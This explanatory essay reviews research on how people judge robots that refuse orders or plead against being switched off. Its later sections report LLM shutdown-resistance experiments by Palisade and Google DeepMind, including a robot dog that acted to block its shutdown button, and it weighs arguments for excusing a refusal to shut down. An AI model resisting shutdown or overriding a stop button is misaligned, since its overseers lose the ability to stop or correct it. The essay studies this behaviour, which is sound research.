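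### An order that most people support

The order in the nurse's story was easy to oppose, but the one in *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017) had most people's support. A military team is about to fire a missile at terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing when a child enters the blast zone. The commanders approve the strike anyway. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or a disembodied AI then decides whether to launch the missile or cancel the strike. In two follow-up experiments, before participants learned the decision, more than 80% said the agent should launch, with almost no difference between the human and the machines.

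The table gives the share of participants in the first experiment who called the decision morally wrong.

| Decision | Human pilot | Drone or AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the strike | 26% | 20% |
| Launched the strike | 15% | 28% |

The pilot who cancelled had an obvious reason, since the child might otherwise die, but more people condemned him than condemned the pilot who launched. A good reason for refusing is not always enough, because observers also weigh it against what the order was meant to achieve. Participants in the nurse's story knew that the medicine wasn't essential, while participants in the pilot's story believed that cancelling could let a bombing go ahead. The supervisor's judgement of the patrol robot may also depend on why she wanted it off. Escorting a cleaner to safety easily outweighs her order if she was only saving electricity, but it may not if the robot was about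 to roll into a crowded loading bay.

Malle and colleagues suggest that people see a human pilot as part of the chain of command, which makes him more justified in launching an approved strike and less justified in cancelling one. People may see a machine as further outside the chain. To test this, the researchers gave some pilots full authority to decide. On a 100-point scale, people blamed the ordinary pilot over 20 points more for cancelling than for launching, but blamed the pilot with full authority only 8.5 points more. The gap shrank as predicted, but the change could be due to chance (p = .07).

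These figures also leave out many participants in the first experiment, because the researchers excluded anyone who denied that the machine could be a moral agent. That was 51% of those who read about the drone and 29% of those who read about the AI. The commanders had also approved the strike without ordering anyone to carry it out, so cancelling it was a milder act of defiance than ignoring a stop button.

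### Whether people think a machine can be insubordinate

If people do see machines as outside the chain of command, they may not regard a robot's disobedience as an offence against authority. In *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations*, Maninger and Shank (2022) compared how people classify the same wrongs committed by humans and by machines. They used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into a few basic areas, and studied six violations: harm, unfairness, betrayal, degradation, oppression and subversion (defying or undermining an authority). They rewrote stories about people to be about machines, so a zoo trainer who jabs a dolphin became a dog-training robot that jabs a dog.

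Across all six areas, participants were more likely to say that a machine had done nothing wrong, or that its wrong was of a different kind from the human's. They also blamed machines less. For authority, they were less likely to classify a machine's act as subversion. Maninger and Shank had expected this because subversion depends on having a place in a hierarchy, which people rarely give machines, while harm depends only on what happens to the victim.

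The result for authority calls for some caution because participants did not see one of the three authority stories as a moral violation, even when a human was the culprit. Still, the result suggests that someone who watches the patrol robot ignore its supervisor might call it dangerous but not disobedient, or might see nothing wrong until somebody gets hurt.

Blame for machines also depended more on their perceived ability and intention in every area except harm. Most shutdown refusals injure nobody, so whether people see a fault or an intention may affect blame for them more than it affects blame for an injury. Maninger and Shank worry that if people do not see a machine's defiance as immoral, machines may undermine authority without social backlash. A refusal to shut down would be a good example, since the supervisor may have lost the chance to stop the machine by the time it hurts someone.

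Some people see a robot's refusal as programming rather than defiance. In experiments reported in *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence* (Wilson, Stefanik and Shank, 2022), participants rated AIs as less wrong, less intentional and less blameworthy than humans in the same situations. In their comments, they often described the AI as programmed and therefore not intending the result. This differs from seeing a malfunction, because a programmed machine may be working exactly as its makers intended. An observer who thinks the patrol robot is "just programmed that way" has no reason to have it repaired, but may well want to complain to the manufacturer.

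### Reasons that a robot gives for saying no

A robot that can speak may give its own reason for refusing. In *Tact in Noncompliance* (2019), Jackson, Wen and Williams studied how firmly a robot should word its refusal. They showed 58 people videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, teaching two students the game Battleship. When one student leaves the room, the other asks Pepper either for a hint or to check whether there is money in the absent student's wallet. Pepper declines with either a pointed question about whether the student should be asking or a rebuke that calls the request wrong. Every participant saw all four combinations of request and refusal.

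Participants found the rebuke far too harsh a reply to the request for a hint, and only this combination clearly made Pepper less likeable. There was only weak evidence that they found the question too gentle a reply to the request about the wallet. Jackson and colleagues conclude that a refusal should be as firm as the offence is serious, and that a robot should err on the gentle side. The second recommendation has better support, because being too gentle did little harm to participants' opinion of Pepper. The wording had no meaningful effect on how serious participants thought the request was, or on whether they thought it was permissible for Pepper to comply.

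A supervisor who presses a stop button has usually done nothing wrong, so if this pattern holds, people would find any reproach from the robot too harsh. But because Pepper refused in every video, the experiment can't show how much people minded the refusal itself.

Choosing between "I cannot" and "I will not" is close to choosing between a fault and an intention, though sometimes both replies are true. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (2025), Hanson, Briggs and colleagues showed 97 Americans videos in which a man or woman tells the robot NAO to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup is empty or holds water or hot coffee. Participants were told beforehand that pushing was somewhat challenging for the robot and throwing nearly impossible. Each participant saw three of the nine combinations of action and contents, and chose the best of four replies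 for each.

| Reason in the robot's reply | Times chosen, out of 291 |
|---|---|
| The act would be wrong | 132 |
| The act would be wrong, and the robot might fail | 126 |
| The robot might fail | 13 |
| No reason | 20 |

Participants chose a reply with a moral reason 89% of the time, and neither the contents of the cup nor the difficulty of the task changed this. Even when the robot was certain to fail, they chose the reply that cited only inability in just 5 of 97 cases. Weak excuses, such as the 10% chance of failure the robot cited for the easiest task, therefore don't fully explain why so few chose that reply. One participant said that the robot's ability to throw should not decide whether it throws liquid on people. Some who wanted both reasons thought that hearing about the robot's limits would help people oversee it.

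All four replies in the experiment began with "I cannot do that", even those that appealed to morality, so it did not directly compare "I cannot" with "I will not". It also measured which reply people preferred, not how much they blamed the robot. Hanson and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Malle and Phillips that robots lose less trust and draw less blame when they justify a decision with a moral principle than when they correctly state its cause.

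For an immoral order, then, people want a robot to present its refusal as principled. The preference could easily reverse for an order to stop, though nobody seems to have tested this. "I cannot stop because my brake relay has stuck" describes a problem that someone can fix, whereas "I will not stop" needs a justification that a robot on an ordinary patrol does not have.

### Refusing a task and refusing to stop

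These robots all refused a task, usually one that would hurt another person. After Lena refuses to force the patient, the physician can give the medicine herself, send another nurse or switch the robot off. A robot that refuses to power down removes that last option. If its judgement is bad, the supervisor also loses her means of correcting what it does next. It also goes on acting, whereas refusing a task normally means doing nothing.

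Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, describe experiments in which people told a robot to knock down a tower of drink cans that it had just built. The robot protested, and kept protesting when they repeated the order, but gave way after three repeated requests. Between a third and a half of participants stopped before that point, influenced by the robot even though it would have obeyed if they had kept asking.

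Briggs and colleagues also list five conditions that a robot should check before it accepts an order: whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to, whether its other goals allow it to do the task now, whether its role obliges it to obey this person, and whether the act would break a moral norm. The list is sensible for tasks but risky for a stop order. Under the third condition, the metre-counting robot could refuse to stop every time, since it always has another metre to cover. In an example closer to shutdown, someone orders a robot to walk off a cliff. Briggs and colleagues want the robot to object, because the order may be mistaken or malicious and the robot's owners would not want to lose it. That concern for the owners' interests does not apply when an owner presses a switch that does the robot no damage.

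One argument for excusing a refusal to shut down when the robot has a good reason is that supervisors make mistakes about stop orders, as they do about other orders. The supervisor may not know about the smoke. If she would withdraw the order as soon as she learned of it, the robot serves her real aims by leading the cleaner out first. In Malle and colleagues' theory of blame, people assign little blame for an intentional act when the reasons justify it, and it is hard to see why shutdown should be an exception.

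The opposing argument is that people most need a stop button when the robot's judgement has gone wrong, and a robot with bad judgement will often think its reasons are good. In practice, a robot allowed to refuse for good reasons is therefore allowed to refuse whenever it believes it has a good reason.

Some made-up numbers show how often a robot could be wrong to refuse. Suppose stopping at once would hurt someone in five of 1,000 stop orders, and the robot recognises four of those cases. Suppose it also sees a danger that isn't there in 2% of the other 995, or about 20. It would refuse about 24 times and be right in only four. The real proportion of correct refusals could be even lower, because a malfunctioning robot will probably imagine more dangers and people will press its stop button more often.

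A defender of the first argument could accept these numbers, because four people's safety matters more than twenty needless laps of a warehouse. But some needless refusals will do far more harm than a wasted lap, if the robot carries on with the very thing the supervisor was trying to stop. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much damage the robot could do in the worst case, and on whether anyone has another way to stop it. Designers can also plan for exceptions, such as by having a nursing robot lower a patient safely before it powers down. They then choose the reason for the delay and can change it.

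The two arguments are easier to reconcile if we separate blame from permission. The supervisor can be grateful that the robot led the cleaner out and think it deserves no criticism, but still ask an engineer to make sure it can never override the button again.

Weapons raise a similar dilemma. *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes a drone that has lost contact with its operator and finds women and children near its target. It can protect them only by refusing its order, but letting drones refuse orders would conflict with the human control that governments promise. Part of the dilemma goes away if the drone may refuse to attack but may not refuse a recall. A drone that has called off a strike can still obey a recall, so a machine can be given wide freedom to refuse tasks without being allowed to refuse shutdown.

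The data are mainly relevant to the argument that a good reason can excuse a refusal. In these data, people sometimes approved when a robot deliberately defied an order, depending on the robot's reason and on what the order was for. None of the robots disabled or evaded its own off switch, so the data do not show that this approval extends to shutdown. Approval ratings also cannot settle the opposing argument, which is about what people should allow robots to do.

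The stories also made the robot's reasons unusually easy to trust. The narrator told readers that the patient could do without the medicine, so they knew Lena was right about that. But if the patrol robot tells the supervisor that it must stay on because there is smoke in the next aisle, she has only its word until she goes to look.

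## What people do when a robot asks to stay on

In the experiments whose setting is closest to a shutdown refusal, robots begged or said that they were afraid, and participants had to decide whether to switch them off. A supervisor can go and look if the patrol robot reports smoke in the next aisle, but these participants had nothing to check. Unlike the studies built on stories, these experiments gave people a real off switch, and the researchers mainly recorded whether each person used it and how long that took.

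Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do!*, timed people switching off iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable face. Each participant first played the code-breaking game Mastermind with it for eight minutes. The robot's suggestions were either clever or poor, and it either asked politely to make one or insisted that it was its turn. The instructions warned that switching iCat off would erase its memory and personality for ever. When the experimenter gave the order to switch it off over a walkie-talkie, the robot began to beg, and its speech slowed as the participant turned the dial.

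All 38 participants in the analysis switched the robot off. They took an average of 34.5 seconds with the clever, agreeable robot and 11.8 seconds with the unhelpful, disagreeable one. These averages are rough because they come from only eight and eleven people, respectively. Once people started turning the dial, they finished within a second or two on average, so nearly all of the delay came before they touched it.

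### Thirteen people who gave way

Because iCat begged every participant, the experiment can't show what difference the begging made. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (2018), Horstmann, Bock and colleagues compared a robot that objected to being switched off with one that stayed silent. They recruited 89 volunteers, almost all students, and analysed results from 85. Each volunteer planned a week's activities with NAO and then answered its questions, such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The volunteers believed they were helping to test a new algorithm, but an experimenter in another room was choosing the robot's replies from a script.

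For some participants the conversation was social. NAO joked and talked about itself, claiming that it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself. For the others it was functional, and NAO only confirmed their choice of pizza before moving on. After about ten minutes, the experimenter told participants over a loudspeaker that they could switch off the robot if they liked. With half of the participants, NAO then cried out, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would not brighten up again.

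Of the 43 people who heard this objection, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. Since Horstmann and colleagues assigned people to the two groups at random, this is strong evidence that the objection caused the difference. Whether the earlier conversation had been social or functional had no reliable effect on the decision.

The 14 people who left NAO on explained why in their own words, and some gave more than one reason.

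| Reason for leaving the robot on | Number of people |
|---|---|
| They felt sorry for it because of its fear | 8 |
| They did not want to act against its will | 6 |
| They thought they had a free choice | 3 |
| They wondered whether it would go on interacting | 2 |
| They were afraid of doing something wrong | 2 |
| Its objection surprised them | 1 |

None of the published reasons mentions a malfunction. The researchers based their categories on the answers, so they would probably have given a remark about a fault its own category. Participants also had grounds to consider a fault, since the researchers had told them that the cameras in the room were for checking whether the robot made mistakes. By contrast, people who played rock-paper-scissors with a robot tended to suspect a malfunction when it announced a false result.

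But this is weak evidence that people rarely see a plea as a fault. Even if a tenth of all people who leave a robot on suspected a fault, a group of 14 could easily include none of them. People who suspected a glitch may have been more likely to switch NAO off. Horstmann and colleagues also asked the participants who switched it off for their reasons, but published only the reasons for leaving it on.

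The six people who mentioned the robot's will thought NAO was trying to stay on, which is close to seeing an intention. None of the answers that Horstmann and colleagues quote criticises it for this, and one man wrote that he would have felt guilty about acting against its will. Among people who spared the robot, seeing an intention went with sympathy for it. In the stories about pollution and violence, by contrast, people blamed a robot more when it seemed to know what it was doing. NAO hadn't hurt anyone, and it wasn't clearly defying an order, because the experimenter had offered participants a choice.

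### Why people waited longest for the functional robot

The researchers also timed the participants who did switch NAO off, from the end of the last remark they heard to their first push of the button.

| Earlier conversation | Robot objected | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Functional | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

Horstmann and colleagues had expected people to hesitate longest over a robot that had chatted with them. They explain the opposite result by what participants had come to expect. The functional robot had behaved like a machine for ten minutes, so when it suddenly spoke of fear, people had to work out how this fitted with its earlier behaviour. The social robot had already told them about its birthday and its love of sunshine, so they could quickly make sense of another emotional remark.

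The results on liking fit this explanation. Participants liked the social robot more, and those who liked NAO more tended to be more anxious after the episode. But how much they liked it did not explain how long they waited. Participants therefore seem to have paused after a functional conversation more out of puzzlement than affection.

Nobody measured puzzlement directly, however, and the delay could have other causes. Participants who were keen on technology hesitated longer when the robot objected, but those with little interest in technology did not. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the keen participants were curious about what the robot would do next. Some participants might also have suspected a bug and waited to see whether it would pass. Or perhaps the social robot had made so many absurd claims that its plea sounded like another joke, easy to ignore.

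The difference itself is also less certain than reported. The published averages imply that the slowest group contained only 14 people, and their times varied so much that a few very slow participants must have pulled the average up. The researchers report that a gap this large between the two groups that heard the objection would arise by chance only 0.4% of the time. A test that allows for the much greater variation in the slower group gives a figure between 7% and 8%.

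### A plea against an earlier order

Participants in that experiment disagreed about whether the loudspeaker announcement was a request or an offer. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) removed the ambiguity in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* by telling 106 students in Hungary, before they started, to turn NAO off when they finished.

The main task was to guide the robot across a table covered with pictures of landscapes. Some students were in charge and allowed or forbade each of NAO's steps. Others were its equals, because they had to cross a table of their own and the robot controlled their steps in the same way. A third group only described to NAO a route through an imaginary landscape. In every case, as the student was about to turn the robot off, it asked them not to and said it was afraid of the dark.

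Thirty-five students (33%) did not turn NAO off at that point. Őrsi and colleagues describe them as complying with the robot's request, but the figure includes students who told the experimenter, who was behind a partition in the same room, that they didn't know what to do. The experimenter assured the reluctant students that turning NAO off was safe and would not harm it, and all of them then did so. The 33% is similar to the 30% who left NAO on after its objection in the earlier experiment, but it is weaker evidence that people comply with the robot, because many of these students may only have wanted to check with the person in charge.

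Being in charge of the robot made no reliable difference to whether students turned it off. Ten of the 35 students in charge left NAO on at first, compared with 13 of the 38 equals and 12 of the 33 who had only talked to it. Those in charge did seem relatively quick to turn the robot off and relatively slow to decide to leave it on. Őrsi and colleagues suggest that these students found it hardest to accept that the robot might control them. This is plausible, but the slower decisions came from only ten people, and the three groups also differed in how much they had to say to NAO. If the pattern holds, having authority over the patrol robot might make a supervisor quicker to dismiss its plea, but no more likely to dismiss it.

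Őrsi and colleagues also conclude that people with more positive attitudes towards robots are more likely to leave them on. But they found no reliable difference when they compared the two groups' scores for negative attitudes directly. The effect appeared only in a statistical model that also included how tense and uncomfortable the students had felt. In that model, each extra point on the seven-point scale of negative attitudes multiplied the odds of turning the robot off by 1.67. The researchers chose this model after trying several versions, the first of which included many more factors and didn't fit the data. The finding therefore needs to be tested in a new study.

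Students who reported more tension after NAO's plea were also more likely to leave it on. But one of the tension questions was whether they had been very unsure about turning the robot off. A student who had just told the experimenter that she didn't know what to do would naturally say yes, so the link between tension and leaving the robot on is partly circular.

In interviews after the Hungarian sessions, 51 of the 106 students expressed surprise, 27 uncertainty and 26 fear. Ten dismissed the robot, one of them saying, "But it's just a robot." In the German experiment, only one of the 14 people who left NAO on gave surprise as a reason. The two results are compatible, because people can be surprised by a plea without sparing the robot for that reason, and the Hungarian interviews covered the whole session. The Hungarian coders counted emotions rather than explanations, so there is no way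 to tell from their figures how many students suspected a fault.

### How a robot goes off

People can see more than a technical event in a robot's shutdown even when the robot doesn't speak. *It was Tragic* reports an experiment in which forty students sorted screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm leaned and nodded as if it were following their work. The researcher then asked them to switch the arm off to prevent overheating. For half of the students, all the motors cut out at once and the arm collapsed, while for the others it slowly folded in on itself before the motors went off.

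Of the 20 students who saw the arm collapse, 17 described the event in negative terms, such as "dying" or "lifeless". Of the 20 who saw it fold, 17 used neutral terms, such as "going to sleep". They also rated the folding arm as more intelligent and more lifelike. Everyone had pressed the same switch with the same result, so the final movement must have changed how they understood it. The words alone are weaker evidence that the students saw the arm as a creature, because people also call a battery dead. But some went further, and one woman called the collapse tragic and "kind of sad".

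One woman who saw the arm fold thought for a moment that it had broken down. The researchers count her among the students who saw the movement in human terms, although she plainly saw a fault. Her mistake is understandable, since the arm kept moving after she had pressed the off switch. Most of the others who saw it fold thought it was settling down or returning to its place. So people don't necessarily see a refusal when a machine keeps moving after a stop command, provided the movement looks like a way of stopping. By extrapolation, the supervisor might accept the patrol robot driving straight to its dock after she pressed the button, but not carrying on with its round.

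### What hesitation measures

Bartneck and colleagues used hesitation as a measure of how alive the robot seemed. They reasoned that people would not hesitate to switch off something lifeless, because doing so does it no harm. But they had no separate measure of how alive participants thought iCat was. They also acknowledge that a clever robot may have looked more expensive, and people are careful with expensive things. Their clock kept running while the robot begged, so a participant who politely let it finish would have counted as hesitant. Horstmann and colleagues avoided this problem by starting the clock after NAO had finished speaking.

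Sympathy is a better explanation for leaving NAO on than for pausing before switching it off. Eight of the 14 people who left it on said they felt sorry for it. But among those who switched it off, the longest pauses came after the functional conversation, which had made people like the robot less. Sympathy also doesn't always stop people from harming a robot. Horstmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants had to give a robot increasingly strong electric shocks. The participants showed compassion for the robot and were uncomfortable, but all of them went up to the maximum with an experimenter urging them on.

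Another possibility is that people who have received conflicting instructions wait for someone to settle the matter. This is more plausible than the idea that they obey whoever spoke last, which can't be the whole explanation. In the experiments with iCat and NAO, a robot that objected always spoke last before the participant decided, but most participants switched it off anyway, and with iCat all of them did. In Hungary, a few words from the experimenter got every reluctant student to turn NAO off. The experimenter both gave permission and promised that the robot would come to no harm, so the words could have worked by restoring the experimenter's authority or by easing the students' sympathy.

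People might also hesitate because they believe the robot has a mind. Őrsi and colleagues cite an experiment by Spatola in which a robot protested against a human's request to switch it off. People who believed that the mind is separate from the body were more likely to switch it off, perhaps because they doubted that a machine could have a mind.

Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (2014), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, found no such link between people's views of a robot and what they did. They had 27 students take part in a version of the can-tower experiment, in which a robot protests against an order to knock a tower down. The seven who left the tower standing did not attribute reliably more agency to the robot than those who persisted, though a difference could easily go undetected in a group this small. Of the six who gave a reason for stopping, five were uneasy about distressing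 the robot or forcing it to continue, and one doubted that it would ever obey. So a person can give way to a robot's protest without any sympathy for it.

Even a clear link between hesitating to switch off a robot and believing it has a mind would not show which came first. The title of *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* (2017) suggests that people may credit a robot with more of a mind because they have helped it. Someone who spares a robot may therefore decide afterwards that it has feelings.

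People can also hesitate to switch off a robot without believing that it wants to stay on. In *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots*, Cummins quotes Bartneck as writing that today's robots "do not care" whether they stay on. Someone who fully agrees with him might still wait a few seconds because a voice has asked her not to switch the robot off.

A pause is therefore weak evidence of whether a person sees a fault or an intention. Participants may wait because they suspect a bug and expect it to clear, or because they think the robot is frightened and pity it. They may press the button at once because they think the robot is being defiant, or because they think the plea is only a recording. To distinguish these reasons, researchers have to ask participants what they thought was happening. *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet* (2021) makes a general case for including more open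 questions in research on human-robot interaction.

### Asking to stay on and staying on

These robots objected to being shut down but did nothing else to prevent it, and they went off once someone operated the switch correctly. If the patrol robot asked the supervisor to leave it running and then stopped when she pressed the button, it would not have refused to shut down. Someone who gives in to a plea can still switch the robot off later, so the share of people who leave a pleading robot on is a poor guide to how many would accept a robot that overrides the button.

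Participants also faced a different moral question, whether it would be wrong for them to switch the robot off, and researchers seldom asked whether it was wrong for the robot to object. The same is true of the study in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), in which 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spent a quarter of an hour with the robot Robovie. *The Robot Who Knew Too Much* describes how an experimenter then put Robovie in a closet despite its objections. Researchers interviewed the children afterwards to explore whether they gave the robot social and moral standing, which concerns how people may treat a robot more than how it ought to behave.

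Briggs and colleagues came closer to testing this in their can-tower study, which asked 27 students how far the robot was "supposed to" obey and what they took those words to mean. About 13 took them to mean that someone had designed or programmed the robot to obey. This implies that a disobedient robot isn't working as intended, which is close to calling it defective. Six thought the robot could have done otherwise but ought to have obeyed, which is close to calling its refusal wrong. One of them wrote that it had been told to obey every command "but chose not to". The remaining eight said that the task required obedience or that robots in general should obey people. Few other experiments show this split among people who have just dealt with a robot in person. However, the robot was ordered to knock down a tower rather than shut down, and nobody asked the students directly whether it was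 faulty or had done wrong.

Horstmann and colleagues also accidentally created something close to a real shutdown refusal. NAO shuts down only if someone holds its button down, and a short press makes it give a status report instead. The experimenter had explained this at the start, but 35 of the 71 people who tried to switch the robot off failed at the first attempt. Some needed as many as seven attempts, and eleven people needed help from the experimenter. Some of those who found the robot still running had probably just heard it beg. They tried again, as the warehouse supervisor did. The published results do not show whether they blamed their own technique, suspected a broken button or thought NAO was refusing to shut down.

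## How researchers and the press read real cases of shutdown resistance

Large language models are AI systems that produce text and can also operate a computer by writing commands. When one refuses to shut down in a test, researchers can look for the cause far more thoroughly than anyone did when the NAO robot stayed on after a failed button press. They can repeat the test a thousand times, change one sentence of the instructions, and see whether the model still refuses. Even so, well-informed people disagree about whether these cases show a fault, a conflict between instructions, or a goal.

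### Maths problems and a shutdown warning

The largest study comes from Palisade Research, a group that investigates how people might lose control of AI systems. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, report more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Each model had to solve a list of maths problems, requesting each one with the same command. Partway through, the model saw a warning that its next request would start a script to switch it off. The researchers counted a trial as resistance if the model still answered later problems.

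Models differed widely in how often they resisted shutdown. According to Thorstad, the three most capable (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. When the user's message told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials. Its rate fell to 2% only when they told it that shutdown took priority "over literally any other instruction".

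The highest rate of interference in the study, 97%, also came from trials in which models were explicitly told not to interfere. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models were less likely to obey this instruction when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives before the user's first message. The 97% probably comes from those trials, since even Grok 4 interfered in only 72% of trials when a similar instruction was in the user's message.

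The shutdown mechanism worked in these trials, and the models acted against it, so the resistance did not come from a broken part such as a corroded contact. But the system prompt result suggests a different kind of defect. Developers use the system prompt to set limits that users are not supposed to override, so a model that gives it less weight than the user's message has its priorities in the wrong order, whatever its goal.

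Thorstad thinks the problem lies largely with Grok 4, and that most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. This is fair for trials where the user told the model to allow shutdown. Without that instruction, GPT-5 and o3 resisted about nine times in ten, which Thorstad attributes to the task they had to finish.

### A robot dog on patrol

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a technical report from February 2026, describes a similar test on a four-legged robot much like the supervisor's patrol robot. A language model controlled the robot, received images from its camera, and had instructions to patrol a room. Pressing a big red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would shut the robot down at its next action. In some trials, the model detected a person pressing the button and then acted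 to prevent the shutdown.

| Setting | Did the model have an explicit instruction to allow shutdown? | Trials with resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Physical robot | No | 3 of 10 |
| Simulation | No | 52 of 100 |
| Simulation | Yes | 2 of 100 |

With only ten trials, the physical robot's true rate of resistance could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so these figures don't show that it resists less often than the simulated one. The fall from 52 to 2 in simulation is far too large to be due to chance.

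This is the closest real case to the warehouse. A broken switch is an unlikely explanation, as it was when the patrol robot turned away from the supervisor's hand, but it is harder to tell whether the model resisted because its instructions conflicted or because it was pursuing a goal. The model had an order to patrol, and in the first two rows of the table it had no explicit order to let anyone stop it, only a labelled button and a person pressing it. Most people would understand what pressing the button meant. But adding a single instruction removed nearly all of the resistance, so the model's behaviour clearly depended heavily on what the researchers had told it.

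The experiment measured what the robot did. Nobody showed the trials to onlookers and asked whether the dog had malfunctioned or done wrong.

### Which instruction came first

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigates what caused the resistance in the maths test. The company's interpretability team, which studies how AI models arrive at what they do, built a similar environment and tried it mainly on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to collect problems one at a time and submit all the answers at the end. The third problem came with a warning that asking for another would shut the machine down, so a model that obeyed would never hand in its work.

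The team ran 1,000 trials of each version and counted how often the model correctly requested the next problem straight away.

| What the team told the model | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown before the warning | 7% |
| A shutdown warning might come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown came before every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after it was wiped | 100% |
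| Nothing in advance, but the order to shut down came only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

The first figure overstates resistance, because the team counted every other response as non-compliance. A model that submitted its answers early, or only looked around before shutting down, failed this test but would have passed Palisade's. In some trials the model made no request because it treated doing nothing as the way to accept shutdown, and the team counted those trials as non-compliance too.

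The team fixed this misunderstanding by telling the model to keep asking for problems, but it settled the order of priority at the same time. The rise from 84% to 100% therefore combines the effects of both clarifications, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

The researchers also read the reasoning that the model wrote out before acting. Whenever Gemini did not comply immediately, it had written that it needed to finish its main task, or at least not lose its work. It also often wrote that the shutdown message might be a trick that was part of the real challenge. This appeared in a third of the non-compliant trials in the first version and 89% in the second, though Gemini failed to comply far less often in the second. Gemini did this classification, and people checked a sample.

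The team concluded that the model had misunderstood which instruction took priority, and that its behaviour could be explained without a survival drive. It described the danger as an accident, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm, rather than a model pursuing its own agenda. The best evidence for this reading is the last row of the table, where the model stopped resisting once it had no work left to protect. This condition is close to the test of cancelling the robot's task.

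The threat to wipe and replace the model is weaker evidence. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more in that version, but the team saw no resistance. They would probably have seen it if it occurred in even one trial in 300. But the team accepts that a model that suspects a trick may not believe the threat. Thorstad describes this version as one in which the model learned the reason for the shutdown, and suggests that giving reasons helps. The experiment can't show that, because compliance had already reached 100% before the team added any reason.

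### What remained after the instructions were clear

Palisade published its own follow-up while the DeepMind team was still preparing its analysis. Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, which reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it. The Grok 4 figures matter most, because a model that keeps going after being told to allow shutdown even at the cost of the task can hardly be unsure which takes priority, unless it reads instructions badly.

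Google DeepMind tested Palisade's wording in its own environment and found that it worked less well than DeepMind's wording, so part of the disagreement is about phrasing. With DeepMind's wording, o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, also complied in every one of 500 trials each. But the team did not test Grok 4, the model that resisted most, so its explanation is well supported for three models and only a guess for Grok 4.

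Grok 4's last result fits both explanations, which may describe the same fact. Its resistance fell to 2% once shutdown outranked every other instruction. Those who blame conflicting instructions can say the model had ranked the task too high until then, while those who see a goal can say it must value the task highly if it gives it up only under the most emphatic order.

The DeepMind team expected that resistance might return in a modified environment despite its instructions, and it did not rule out that the models had a mild preference for staying on. It argued that the maths test could not measure such a preference because small changes of wording affected the models so strongly.

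### Whether a goal requires a wish to survive

Readers who commented on the DeepMind analysis objected to the choice in its title. One argued that the model had probably recognised that shutdown would get in the way of its goal, as it would for almost any goal, and had complied only because it cared more about explicit orders. On this view, a clear instruction outweighs the model's reason to stay on but doesn't remove it. The commenter also doubted that developers could keep adding an instruction for every harmful shortcut a model might find.

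A member of the team replied that the results fitted a narrower explanation. The model had a task that shutdown would have ended, so it avoided shutdown for as long as that was true. This explanation does not require training to have given the model a general tendency to keep itself running. The team member thought such a tendency was possible, but no longer counted the maths test as evidence for it.

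The team member and the commenter agree that the model treated staying on as a means, not an end, but they disagree about how worrying that is. The team member thought a model that takes its goals from its instructions is much safer than one with its own goals, because people can tell it plainly what to put first. The commenter answered that a model carries about the same risk if it works out anew each session that staying on is useful. The team member also conceded that telling the model to obey the user's intent would probably not have been enough here, because it didn't know what the user intended and suspected that the real test was to get around the shutdown.

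Another commenter compared the model to someone taking a maths quiz who has been told by the examiner to let anyone who comes for their pen take it, and asked whether that person would hide the pen. A member of the team instead compared it to a player in an escape room who sees the key to the next door and hears a voice say that taking the key will end the game. Most players would assume that the voice was part of the game.

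The quiz comparison makes the model look disobedient, while the escape room comparison makes it look mistaken. If people judge models as they judge each other, they should blame the escape room player much less, because the player believes the organisers want the obstacle beaten. The escape room comparison fits the evidence from Gemini's reasoning better. It does not excuse the design, because a robot that mistakes a real stop order for a puzzle is defective even if its intentions are good.

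### The warning from ape language

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) think that researchers who study AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not want, are too quick to see motives. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. The ape researchers wrote down their animals' most impressive signs and seldom asked how often such signs would turn up by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with a chimpanzee called Nim, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without knowing it.

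Summerfield and colleagues make a similar criticism of an experiment in which AI models played chess against a powerful program. The researchers counted unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game, because an agent making them intentionally might be trying to confuse its opponent. But an unexpected move could equally be a bad one. Similarly, when a tennis player calls a good serve out, an observer can't tell from that one call whether she is cheating or mistaken, and has to see whether her errors form a pattern.

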